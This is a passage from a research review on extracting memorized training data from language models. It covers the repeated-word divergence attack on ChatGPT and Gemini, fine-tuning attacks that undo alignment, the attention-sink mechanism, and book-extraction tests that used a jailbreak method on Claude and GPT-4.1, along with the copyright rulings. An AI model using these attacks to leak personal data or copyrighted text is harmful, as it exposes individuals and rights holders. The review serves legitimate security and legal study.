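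Cooper objects that five words are far too few, and that the summaries can reveal the answer. In an invented example, a summary in the prompt mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a late-night walk "to the marsh". The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to match the book. The study's procedure removes words copied from the prompt only if at least five appear there in a row, so it would count this match as memorization.

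The study's own figures support the criticism. For 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, it reports that the model reproduced 20 to 51 percent of the book, but no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was meant to reproduce. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real novels for comparison, the measure still gave 19.4 percent for *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they described as "near-zero extraction". Cooper says the researchers should also have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

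Cooper is not a neutral critic, having helped write the 2023 and July 2026 papers and published competing measures. But the objection is specific and testable, and Cooper accepts the study's long matches, the longest about 460 words, as genuine extraction. It remains unclear how much of the 85 to 90 percent is genuine extraction, because the study does not report the lengths of the matches behind that figure.

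Calibration also weakens the opposite claim, that extraction is poor evidence of memorization because models can complete text they have never seen. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues and John Morris and colleagues each made this argument in a 2025 paper. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, neither team removed near-copies of training text from its supposedly unseen passages, so some of their counterexamples may be memorized.

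The 2023 finding that ChatGPT leaked training text holds up well. The prompt's single repeated word could not have supplied the long passages that came out. Ordinary predictability is also very unlikely to explain how gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75 percent of the longest ones. On the same 50-token task, OLMo completed only one of 5,000 unseen Wikipedia passages, though it is a different model and was tested on different texts. The exact number of leaked passages is less certain, because Nasr and colleagues had no matched controls for ChatGPT and their rule for counting passages could include predictable text such as the country lists.

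## The repeated-word experiments on ChatGPT and Gemini

Once Nasr and colleagues could recognise copied text automatically, they measured how much of it ChatGPT leaked, and published the results in November 2023. The team's expanded conference paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), added tests of Google's Gemini and a second way of extracting text. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested.

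### A reassuring baseline

The team first ran a standard test from earlier research on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered through its API. In this test, the tester gives a model many short, random fragments of web text, lets it continue each one, and counts the copied tokens. Of the 50 million tokens the model produced, 0.02 percent were part of a run of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the team's nine-terabyte collection.

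Copied text made up 0.02% of the 50 million tokens, or 10,000 tokens. Each copied passage is at least 50 tokens long, so there were at most 10,000 / 50 = 200 passages. Fifty million tokens is about as much text as 400 novels, and the copied part would fill about 25 pages.

Other models copied more. Meta's OPT 1.3B, a small model with modest abilities, copied 0.031 percent of its output. The much larger LLaMA 65B copied 0.79 percent, and RedPajama 7B copied 1.44 percent. The most informative comparison is with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a non-conversational model related to ChatGPT, which copied 0.85 percent. At that rate, 50 million tokens of output would contain 425,000 copied tokens, or as many as 8,500 passages.

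The team suspected that gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized about as much as its sibling, and that alignment training and the chat format kept it from reproducing the text. The model might instead have memorized very little, but larger models generally copied more than smaller ones from the same family, and a model as capable as gpt-3.5-turbo was unlikely to be smaller than OPT 1.3B. The baseline test could not distinguish between these explanations.

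### What came out after the repeated word

When asked to repeat a word forever, gpt-3.5-turbo typically switched to other text after several hundred repetitions. Text copied from its training data then made up roughly 3 percent of tokens, about 150 times the rate in the baseline test and about three times the instruct model's rate. The team's web article, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, reports a figure above 5 percent in the strongest configuration.

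The most productive repeated word the team tried yielded over 160 times as much training text as the least productive. Someone who tried only one or two words could therefore have seen the model stop repeating and produce other text, yet found nothing copied from its training data.

The team recovered over 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in API fees. The 2025 version gives the exact number as 27,171, or about 0.7 cents each. Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters, and the longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000.

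The passages came from all over the web. They included whole poems, paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a *Nature* paper, bibliographic entries from hundreds of other papers, and explicit content. They also included many fragments of JavaScript, which the team thought OpenAI had failed to remove from the web pages in its training data. Sometimes the model ran two memorized texts together, such as two common software licences.

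The researchers used pattern-matching and a language model to search 15,000 outputs for personal details (phone numbers, addresses, names, birthdays and social media handles). They then looked up each candidate in their collection, because a chatbot can easily invent a phone number. They confirmed memorized personal details in 16.9 percent of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain such details, 85.8 percent contained at least some real ones.

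The 2025 paper reports a lower figure, 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5 percent. The later count covers only phone numbers and email addresses, so the lower figure does not show that the leak had shrunk. Both versions describe the people affected as "dozens of individuals", so many of the details presumably belonged to businesses or came up repeatedly. Every detail that the 2023 check confirmed was already in a public collection of web text. The check could not have confirmed a leak of private or licensed data that had never been on the open web.

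### Estimating the total

The team stopped after spending $200, but new passages were still appearing at a nearly constant rate. To estimate how many remained, they borrowed methods that ecologists use to count animals.

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist can catch and mark N fish, release them, and later catch K more. If L of these are marked, the lake holds about NK/L fish. With 100 marked fish and 10 marks among the next 100 caught, the estimate is 1,000. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Memorized passages badly violate this assumption because a model produces some far more readily than others. The easy ones keep reappearing, so the method underestimates how many passages the model has memorized.

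The Good-Turing method does not need that assumption. If a sample contains N sightings in total, and N₁ of the items have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next sighting will be something new is about

N₁ / N

In the ChatGPT sample, 93 percent of the passages appeared once and 4 percent twice. Suppose there were 10,000 distinct passages and the remaining 3 percent appeared three times each. Then N, the total number of sightings, is 9,300 + 800 + 900 = 11,000, and the chance that the next passage is new is 9,300 / 11,000, or about 85 percent. To estimate beyond the next passage, the team used a smoothed version of the method to simulate one sighting after another, updating the counts each time. This gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences.

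The researchers called this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate" and advised against using it. The method gives a number that is much too low when it has too little data, as they had seen with GPT-Neo 6B. They had estimated 3.6 million distinct sequences from one billion tokens of its output, but found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. The estimate for GPT-Neo stabilized only after they had extracted about 500 million sequences, and their ChatGPT sample was more than a thousand times smaller.

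They preferred a comparison. ChatGPT produced new memorized sequences faster than any open model in the study. If its output followed the same curve as GPT-Neo's, the total would be in the hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. (These sequences must overlap heavily, because 100 million separate ones would fill some 20 gigabytes. A single run of 100 tokens contains 51 overlapping sequences of 50.)

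The gigabyte is also a rough guess. The $200 bought only several megabytes, so the team was extrapolating by a factor of a hundred or more from a different model's curve. Such extrapolation can go wrong. In the team's own data, Pythia 1.4B, another open model, at first yielded more distinct text than GPT-Neo 6B, but its output began to repeat sooner and it ended up well behind. At the same rate, extracting a gigabyte from ChatGPT would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, and more as repeats became common.

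It is uncertain why ChatGPT had memorized so much. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times, which makes a smaller, cheaper model perform better, but they had no access to OpenAI's training records. Experiments on open models were consistent with this suspicion. Models trained for many passes over a small dataset output a larger fraction of it than models trained for one or two passes over a large dataset.

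### The test an auditor would have run

When the team ran the standard completion test on the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked, the chat model failed on more than 90 percent of the endings, even with small errors allowed. The instruct model supplied most of them.

| Result for the last 50 tokens | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 3.5% | 75% |
| Exactly or nearly right | about 7.5% | 84% |

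The instruct model's result helps to show where the memorized text came from. OpenAI probably used different data in the later training of the two models, but both had memorized the same passages. The passages therefore most likely came from the original training on web text, and the later training did not erase them.

The percentages do not apply to ChatGPT's training data in general, because the team chose long passages that had already leaked. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of alignment training from that of the chat format, since the two models differ in both. OpenAI had not released the base model, so the researchers used the instruct model as the closest substitute they could get.

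*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* recommends testing the aligned model and the complete system that customers use as well as the base model, because a fault in the base model may never reach customers. For example, a base model trained on the whole web can write hate speech, but nobody would count that as a fault in the finished product, since alignment training is meant to prevent it. Testing the base model is especially important for memorization, because it shows what a failure of the later layers could release.

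### Gemini and the open models

In 2023 the team believed the repeated-word attack worked on no other production model it had tried. For the 2025 version, it ran a similar test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released since then. Gemini diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 outputs. In the divergent outputs, 0.35 percent of the tokens were copied from 23 training documents. The test cost $113.

Each Gemini document therefore cost about $4.90 to extract, more than 600 times the 0.7 cents for a ChatGPT passage. This gap overstates how much safer Gemini was, because part of it reflects what each company charged, and a training document is not the same unit as a passage. The share of copied text was 0.35 percent for Gemini, only about eight or nine times lower than ChatGPT's roughly 3 percent, though the two rates may not cover exactly the same portion of the output. The cost matters more to an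 attacker who wants a large amount of text cheaply, but a low average does not help someone whose details are in one of the 23 documents.

All 12 open models the team tested also diverged, but at very different rates. OPT 1.3B diverged 32 percent of the time and Pythia 1.4B 85 percent. The open models almost never diverged into training text, doing so in fewer than 0.05 percent of cases with the two Pythia models and fewer than 0.14 percent with LLaMA 65B.

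The baseline test showed that these models had memorized plenty of text, and they easily lost track of the repetition. Together, these two properties were not enough to produce a leak like ChatGPT's. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the divergence to a mechanism inside the model, but that mechanism alone does not explain why ChatGPT so often produced memorized text.

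### Fine-tuning

The repeated-word request did not work on GPT-4, but the team's other method, which relied on fine-tuning, did. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and OpenAI sells it as a service. The researchers fine-tuned several chat models so that they went back to continuing text, then gave each model 1,000 short fragments, as in the baseline test. They did not count anything that also appeared in their fine-tuning examples. The table shows the better of two attempts for each model.

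| Model | Outputs with copied text, before | After | Copied tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 23.7% | 0.08% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 20.5% | 0.60% | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

(The 16.9 percent for GPT-3.5 has nothing to do with the 16.9 percent of outputs that contained personal details in the 2023 paper.)

The 2025 paper gives the increase for GPT-3.5 both as 210 times and as over 900 times because the baselines differ. In the fine-tuning experiment, the unmodified model copied 0.08 percent of its tokens, and 16.87 / 0.08 is about 210. The larger figure fits the original baseline of 0.02 percent if that rate was rounded. Dividing by exactly 0.02 gives 844, but dividing by 0.018, which rounds to 0.02, gives 937.

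The lower figure is fairer because both of its rates come from the same experiment. The unchanged instruct model's rate also rose, from 0.85 percent in the earlier experiment to 2.48 percent in this one. Something about the smaller test evidently raised the rates, so dividing its result by the older baseline exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning. Even the 210 is imprecise, since only about three of GPT-3.5's 1,000 outputs before fine-tuning contained any copied text, and one or two more would have changed the ratio considerably. GPT-4 had a higher baseline, so its rate increased only about 19 times, although the fine-tuned model leaked nearly as often as the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The percentages after fine-tuning are therefore more informative than the multiples.

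Fine-tuning also let the researchers ask for particular texts. On passages that had leaked earlier but were kept out of the fine-tuning data, GPT-3.5 supplied the next 50 tokens more than 75 percent of the time. The instruct model had done about as well, so fine-tuning appears to have undone most of what had hidden these passages. For excerpts from published books, the success rate was about 4 percent with GPT-3.5 and 6 percent with GPT-4. The researchers did not know which excerpts OpenAI had trained on, so the rate for books in the training data could be higher.

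Meta released both the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which allows a rough estimate of how much memorized text fine-tuning fails to recover. The 70B base model copied text in 9.6 percent of outputs, and the chat version in none. Fine-tuning the chat version raised its rate to only 3.7 percent. If OpenAI's models behaved similarly, they had memorized more text than this experiment extracted.

### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

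Google appears to be the only large provider that has published a rerun of the repeated-word test on newer models. According to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company again collected 3,750 outputs. The two Gemini 2.0 Flash models diverged about 69 percent of the time and the Gemini 2.5 family about 59 percent, both more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the models diverged, roughly 0.2 percent of their output matched training data, often standard code or web text.

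The newer models thus strayed from the task more often but did not leak more. It is harder to tell whether they leaked less, because the report does not make clear whether the 0.2 percent is a share of the text or of the outputs. If it is a share of the outputs, it is only a handful of cases.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have published comparable figures for their current models, though they may well run such tests privately. The public evidence for OpenAI is mostly the garak scan of gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, and that scan does not test the filters around ChatGPT.

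Google also runs the standard completion test on its own training data. For Gemini 2.5, it used a sample of over 700,000 documents and reports much lower rates of memorization than for earlier models, with no personal information in the memorized output. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes similar results for Google's open models. These results are weaker evidence if Google tested the models after alignment training, because the same kind of test on the aligned ChatGPT missed nearly everything it was known to have memorized.

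A low average leak rate can also hide a few passages that are easy to extract. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) warns that the overall rate can fall while a subset of passages remains extractable. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested three recent open models by giving them the start of training passages. The models wrote the next 50 tokens correctly in about 1 to 2 percent of outputs. For one of them, Comma, the rate was 0.9 percent when the passage occurred once in the training data but 48.5 percent when it occurred at least ten times. Only 26 of the 1,000 test passages were that common, yet they accounted for nearly 60 percent of Comma's successes.

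The fine-tuning result has been repeated on newer commercial models. In the book study that Cooper criticised, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no matching run longer than 26 words from any of the 81 test books, but afterwards the longest runs exceeded 460 words.

A breakdown by length resolves part of the doubt about the study's five-word matches. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6 percent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. But some cases were much stronger than the average, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where runs of more than 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9 percent of the book.

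Liu and colleagues also tested the same books on successive versions of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. On their generous measure, the base model reproduced up to 92 percent of a book, with one unbroken run of 2,680 words. The chat version reproduced 10.5 to 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning raised this to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent.

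## Why repeating one word makes a model lose its task

Unlike fine-tuning, asking ChatGPT to repeat a word did not change the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues could measure how ChatGPT strayed from the task, but they could only guess why.

### After 250 repeats

Token probabilities were not available for ChatGPT's chat model, so the team used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to measure how likely a model is to repeat a word it has already written a given number of times. For single-token words, the probability fell rapidly after about 250 repeats, from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. A run of repeats will more likely than not end within seven more words when the probability is 90 percent, and will almost certainly end at the next word when it is 0.1 percent.

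With words of two or three tokens, the probability of another repeat stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand repeats. The chat model never diverged on such words either, and instead kept repeating them or replied that doing so would not be productive. Long, monotonous text is therefore not enough to cause the failure. The team had no explanation for the difference.

The researchers suspected that a long run of one word affects a model much like the special marker that separates documents in its training text. Developers join many documents into one long sequence, with this marker between them. The text after a marker usually has nothing to do with the text before it, so the model learns to disregard everything before the marker. If users could insert the marker, which OpenAI prevents, the model might drop the conversation and begin a new document.

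The researchers looked for evidence in LLaMA 7B, whose internal numbers they could inspect. As a word was repeated, one list of numbers computed for it in the last layer quickly came to resemble the corresponding list for the marker that opens a text. This did not happen in ordinary text. The finding is a correlation in one model and does not explain how a repeated word comes to resemble the start of a document.

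### Attention and the first token

A language model of this kind passes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, its representation, which every layer updates in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step then processes each token separately.

In the attention step, token i can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model computes a score sᵢⱼ for each token j in that range and turns the scores into weights:

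αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs from 1 to i

The model then uses these weights to average the tokens' *values*, which are lists of numbers computed from their representations, and passes the result to token i. If three tokens have scores of 3, 0 and 0, the first gets about 91 percent of the weight and the others get about 4.5 percent each. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

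The weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models put the surplus mainly on the first few tokens, which they called *attention sinks*. Every later token can draw on the first one, so it is easy for training to give it this role. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, the first token gets almost 80 percent of the attention, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

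Attending to the first token gives a head a way to do nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. The rest of the time, it puts its attention on the first token, whose value is so small that the head adds almost nothing. Idle heads also slow the mixing of information between tokens. In a deep model, too much mixing could make the tokens' representations too similar.

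Xiao and colleagues tested what happens without the sink by having Llama 2 13B read a long book while keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory. They measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the text. Perplexity was 5,158 when the model kept only the most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it also kept the first four tokens of the book. Replacing those four with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their meaning.

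*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that ordinary attention needs a sink for at least one kind of task. In that task, the model must average the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and output zero otherwise. A form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to one can do the same task without a sink.

### How a repeated word passes for a first token

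In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Itay Yona and colleagues asked how a model recognises the first token at all. They studied versions of Llama 1, 2 and 3 and Mistral 7B, and described the process in most detail for Llama 2. It has two stages:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. In Llama 2, the heads in this layer favour tokens other than the one they are updating. The first token has nothing before it, so all its weight falls on itself. This gives it a representation so distinctive that a single neuron, one unit of a feed-forward step, can separate first tokens from all others.
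2. One or two neurons in an early feed-forward step respond to the mark and add very large numbers to the token's representation. These numbers draw attention to it in later layers, which creates the sink.

The first stage really detects a token that receives information only from itself, and a repeated word can imitate this. If a text is one word repeated, the second copy draws on itself and the first copy. Both have the same value, so their average is what the second copy would have received alone. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) proved in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that in models with the most common ways of encoding position, all the copies have the same representation at every layer. They therefore all get the very large numbers, and the sink spreads over the whole run.

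A real request also contains an instruction before the repeated word. Yona and colleagues proved that the instruction has less and less effect on the representation of the last copy as the number of copies grows. If k other tokens come before n copies of a word, the representation of the last copy approaches that of the word standing alone as n increases.

The proof for a single layer relies on a limit to how much weight any one token can get. That limit is e^δ/n, where δ is a constant that depends on the model. The k earlier tokens together get at most k·e^δ/n, and the rest goes to identical copies. If r is the largest size of any value, the result of the attention step differs from that for the lone word by at most

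2rk·e^δ / n

Doubling the length of the run halves this bound. For example, if all tokens got equal weight, a 20-token instruction would get half the attention after 20 copies of the word but only 2 percent after 980.

The theorem does not give the number of copies needed in a real model. In Llama 2, the first attention layer's output had clearly moved towards its output for the word alone within 500 copies. False sinks formed in the four models after several hundred to several thousand copies, though some words never produced them in Llama 2.

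Once the model treats the repeated tokens as a series of first tokens, its later layers give them the attention that normally goes to the real first token. The model then continues roughly as if the word were the start of a new text, much as Nasr and colleagues had guessed.

This may also explain why words of two or three tokens did not cause the failure. In a run of such words, the average mixes different values, so it matches none of the tokens standing alone. The instruction's influence must fade in those runs too, yet the instruct model kept repeating the word, presumably because a language model can continue an obvious pattern without an instruction. The model therefore seems to lose its task because of the false first token, and not simply because the instruction is far away.

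### Switching off the neurons

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons cause the very large numbers by setting the neurons' output to zero. The numbers shrank in all four models, both for the marker at the start of the text and for the repeated words. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance found in 2023, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the effect change.

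The researchers also proposed a correction. It leaves the neuron unchanged at the first token but sets it to an ordinary, inactive value at every later one, so the model keeps its real attention sink and cannot form false ones. The table shows how the correction changed scores on five standard tests, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
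| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC (school science) | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The researchers call these changes negligible. That seems fair for Llama 2, but Mistral's score fell on every test, by 0.68 points on average, which may reflect a small but real loss of ability.

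The evidence that the correction keeps a model on task consists of two example prompts given to Llama 1, with no success rate over a larger set. The experiments therefore support the account of how false sinks form better than the claim that removing them prevents divergence.

The team also found inputs other than exact repetition that disturb the same circuit.

### Later work on other models

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar sequence in Llama and Qwen models. The first token draws only on itself, so attention changes it in the same way in every prompt and pushes its representation towards a particular direction. One or two early layers then amplify any representation that points in that direction. The resulting value grows with the square of the alignment, so doubling the alignment quadruples the value. In the seven models tested,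 more than 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered this amplification when placed first. Most of the exceptions were rare characters that the models had hardly seen in training.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the cause more directly by forcing the 16th token of ordinary text to draw only on itself. The share of heads that treated this token as a sink rose from 0.1 to 74 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 4 to 15 percent in Mistral 7B.

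The researchers then produced the same state with runs of one token, without forcing anything. The very large numbers appeared throughout the run, but when a different token was inserted near the start, the numbers faded after it. These texts were only 64 tokens long, so the fading does not contradict the theorem, which concerns much longer runs. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models but weaker and more dependent on the choice of tokens in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B.

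A model's design can also keep its sink in place. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that when several models were given repeated words, Llama 2 and Bloom lost their usual sink at the first token, while GPT-2 and gpt-oss kept theirs. GPT-2 adds information about position directly to each token's representation, so two copies of a word never have quite the same representation. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learned extra term in the denominator of the attention formula, which absorbs surplus weight without needing a real token. This might help explain why gpt-oss-20b passed nearly all of the repeated-word attempts in the garak scan, but the scan could not show the reason.

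The GPT-2 result gives reason to doubt that the theorem applies to ChatGPT. The proof assumes that position information affects only the attention scores, not the values. Gu and colleagues list GPT-3 among the models that use learned position information, as GPT-2 does. If gpt-3.5-turbo inherited that design, the theorem does not cover it. OpenAI has not published the design, and all the studies of model internals described here used open models, so the explanation for ChatGPT is inferred from related models.

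### Why training text came out

Even if the same mechanism operated in ChatGPT, it would explain only why the model stopped repeating the word, not why it then emitted training text. A model that begins a new text could write anything. LLaMA 7B's repeated tokens came to resemble the start of a document, but the model emitted no training text.

A return to ordinary text-writing also does not explain how much ChatGPT copied, since it copied far more after the repeated word than the instruct model did when continuing web text. Something about the repeated word, or about ChatGPT itself, evidently made memorized passages more likely. Heavy memorization alone would not explain why this request was better at producing those passages than the other prompts.

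Alignment training does not seem to remove the mechanism. Gu and colleagues found a sink at the first token in 92.5 percent of the heads in Llama 2 7B before chat training and 92.9 percent afterwards. A false first token might therefore return an aligned model to the kind of writing it learned in its original training, but even then we would expect the model to produce ordinary web text, most of it not copied from its training data.

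Yona and colleagues say that other models leak training data in the same way, but their main example is weak. When given a repeated word, Pythia 12B explained how 3D printing works, and the researchers found a page in its training data that explained the same steps in different words. Any model that has learned about 3D printing could write such an explanation, and Pythia's text would fail the 50-token test that Nasr and colleagues applied to ChatGPT. Yona and colleagues list how attention sinks lead to leaked training data as an unsolved problem.

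## Extracting books from four commercial models, and what courts have made of it

The repeated-word request made ChatGPT output whatever it happened to have memorized, but copyright owners are concerned with whether a commercial model can write out a particular book. Ahmed and colleagues tested this in August and September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

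### The procedure and the score

The researchers gave the model a short opening from a book, typically the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more until the model refused or wrote that the book had ended, or until they reached a limit on requests. They supplied only the opening, so the rest of the text came from the model.

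Since a model that writes out a 300-page novel will make small slips, the researchers used a score they call near-verbatim recall. A program calculates it in four steps:

1. It finds the runs of words that appear in both the book and the model's output, in the same order.
2. It joins runs separated by no more than two words, then discards any stretch with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins the remaining stretches if no more than ten words separate them, then discards any with fewer than 100 matching words.
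4. It divides the number of matching words that are left by the number of words in the book.

Suppose a story has 1,000 words. A model gets 60 words right, changes one, gets the next 45 right, changes six, and gets another 30 right. Much later it gets an isolated run of 80 words right. The program first joins the 60 and the 45 into a run of 105 words, then adds the 30 to make 135. It discards the run of 80 because it is shorter than 100 words. The score is 135 / 1,000, or 13.5 percent, although the model reproduced 215 words correctly.

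The score uses a strict definition of a match, with a minimum of 100 words, well above the usual standard of about 37 words for claims of extraction. It is more lenient about the rest of the output. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby* scored 97.5 percent but also contained long repeated passages, which do not lower the score. A high score therefore means that the output contains nearly all of the book in the right order, but a reader may still have to pick it out from other text.

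As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None could continue its opening. One novel is a small control, but a control is hardly necessary when the matches are thousands of words long.

### What the models produced

The researchers got their most striking results with the first Harry Potter novel. They used a published method to get past the safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, while Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request.

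| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact stretch | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Even the 4 percent extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. All of it came from the first chapter because the model refused to continue after that. In a separate experiment, the researchers recovered more from GPT-4.1 by putting in more effort and supplying more of the real text, so the model had memorized more than the 4 percent suggests.

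Claude also produced more than 94 percent of each of *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. Of the three, only *1984* is still in copyright in the United States.

These were exceptional cases, as most of the experiments on the eleven in-copyright books recovered 10 percent or less. No model got past the opening of Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*. GPT-4.1 produced nothing that counted toward its score for *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote scenes with the same characters and events in different words, which the score doesn't count, although copyright can also protect against looser copying. Grok scored 1.3 percent on the same book, but the book is so long that this came to about 3,700 words.

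The choice of books also raised the scores. The researchers mostly picked titles that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized unusually well, so the scores are weak evidence of how much of an average novel, let alone an obscure one, could be extracted.

Ahmed and colleagues say the table should not be read as a ranking of the four companies. They adjusted the settings separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, and mostly report the best run. They used the method for getting past safeguards on only two of the models, and it might have changed the results for the others. Changing the settings on just one model, Gemini, made a large difference to how much of the Harry Potter book they extracted. A fair comparison would need many more runs under the same conditions.

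The results also come from tests of models from early and mid-2025. All four companies have since released newer models, and the percentages do not apply to those.

### Is a model that has memorized a book a copy of it?

A copyright owner can object both to a chatbot's reply that reproduces a book and to the model itself. If the weights contain the book, the model may be an unlawful copy even if nobody asks it for the text. Extraction can also weigh against *fair use*, an American defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to accept *transformative* copying, which gives the material a new purpose or meaning. AI companies argue that training is transformative because a model learns from existing text to write new text,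 but this argument is much weaker for passages that the model reproduces.

The American Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a brief moment. Model weights are stable, but it is harder to say whether they contain a book, because a model stores relationships between tokens and not files. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to decide this by asking how easily someone can extract the book.

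On that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel. It can write out nearly the whole book from a short opening, with the same result every time. But the model does not seem to contain *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. His novel was in the training data, but the same procedure produced only new text in a similar style.

Many books fall between these two. Suppose a model produces a certain passage once in 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper argue that the other 999 replies cannot already be stored in the weights, because a model small enough for one data centre would then hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the model makes up those replies, it is hard to say that the passage was already stored. They also give the counterargument that the memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000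 while each of the other replies has a probability of one in 100 million, so the weights clearly hold something specific about that passage. They tentatively conclude that a text which takes thousands of attempts to extract is probably not a copy in the legal sense, even though a computer scientist would call it memorized.

Extraction methods keep improving, so under this test a model could come to "contain" a book because somebody published a better method, even though the model's weights had not changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer may shift in this way but call the result unsatisfying. They would prefer a rule based only on what a model actually outputs.

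The US Copyright Office considers whatever the weights contain to be a fixed copy, because the weights themselves are fixed. Adi Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization and copyright should be kept separate. They say extraction depends so heavily on the prompt and on what the tester already knows that it is not evidence of what is inside the model. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program produces the recognisable image. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, since the model writes the text itself. Their reply is persuasive for the Harry Potter experiments, because an opening sentence and repeated requests to continue cannot supply the rest of a novel.

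The law professor Oren Bracha takes a position close to Haviv's. Lemley and Cooper have some sympathy with it as policy but doubt that it is current law, because American courts have generally refused to limit copyright to copies that communicate something to an audience.

Companies that release their models' weights have the most at stake, because if a model contains a book, every download makes another copy of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep their models on computers they own or rent. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed, and the New York Times has asked for this in its suit against OpenAI.

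A company could still escape liability by arguing that the copying was fair use or too trivial to matter. Courts have sometimes excused films that showed an artwork briefly in the background, where viewers would hardly notice it. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a book might be comparable if effective safeguards keep users from extracting it. If courts agreed, the quality of a company's filters could decide whether its model infringes. No court has yet considered this argument for AI models, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study which found that the triviality defence usually fails in other copyright cases.

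Both scholars have had ties to companies in these disputes. Mark Lemley represented the defendants in the Meta and Anthropic cases but had no clients as of July 2026. A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the book study, was a Microsoft employee until December 2025, and Microsoft is a defendant in the New York Times case.

### Rulings so far

In June 2025, before the book study, federal judges in California issued the two main American rulings on chatbot training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both judges found that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both also noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. The rulings therefore do not settle how a court would rule given strong evidence of extraction.

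In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the remaining claims in *Bartz*. Those claims concerned its downloading of books from pirate sites, not whether Claude could reproduce their text.

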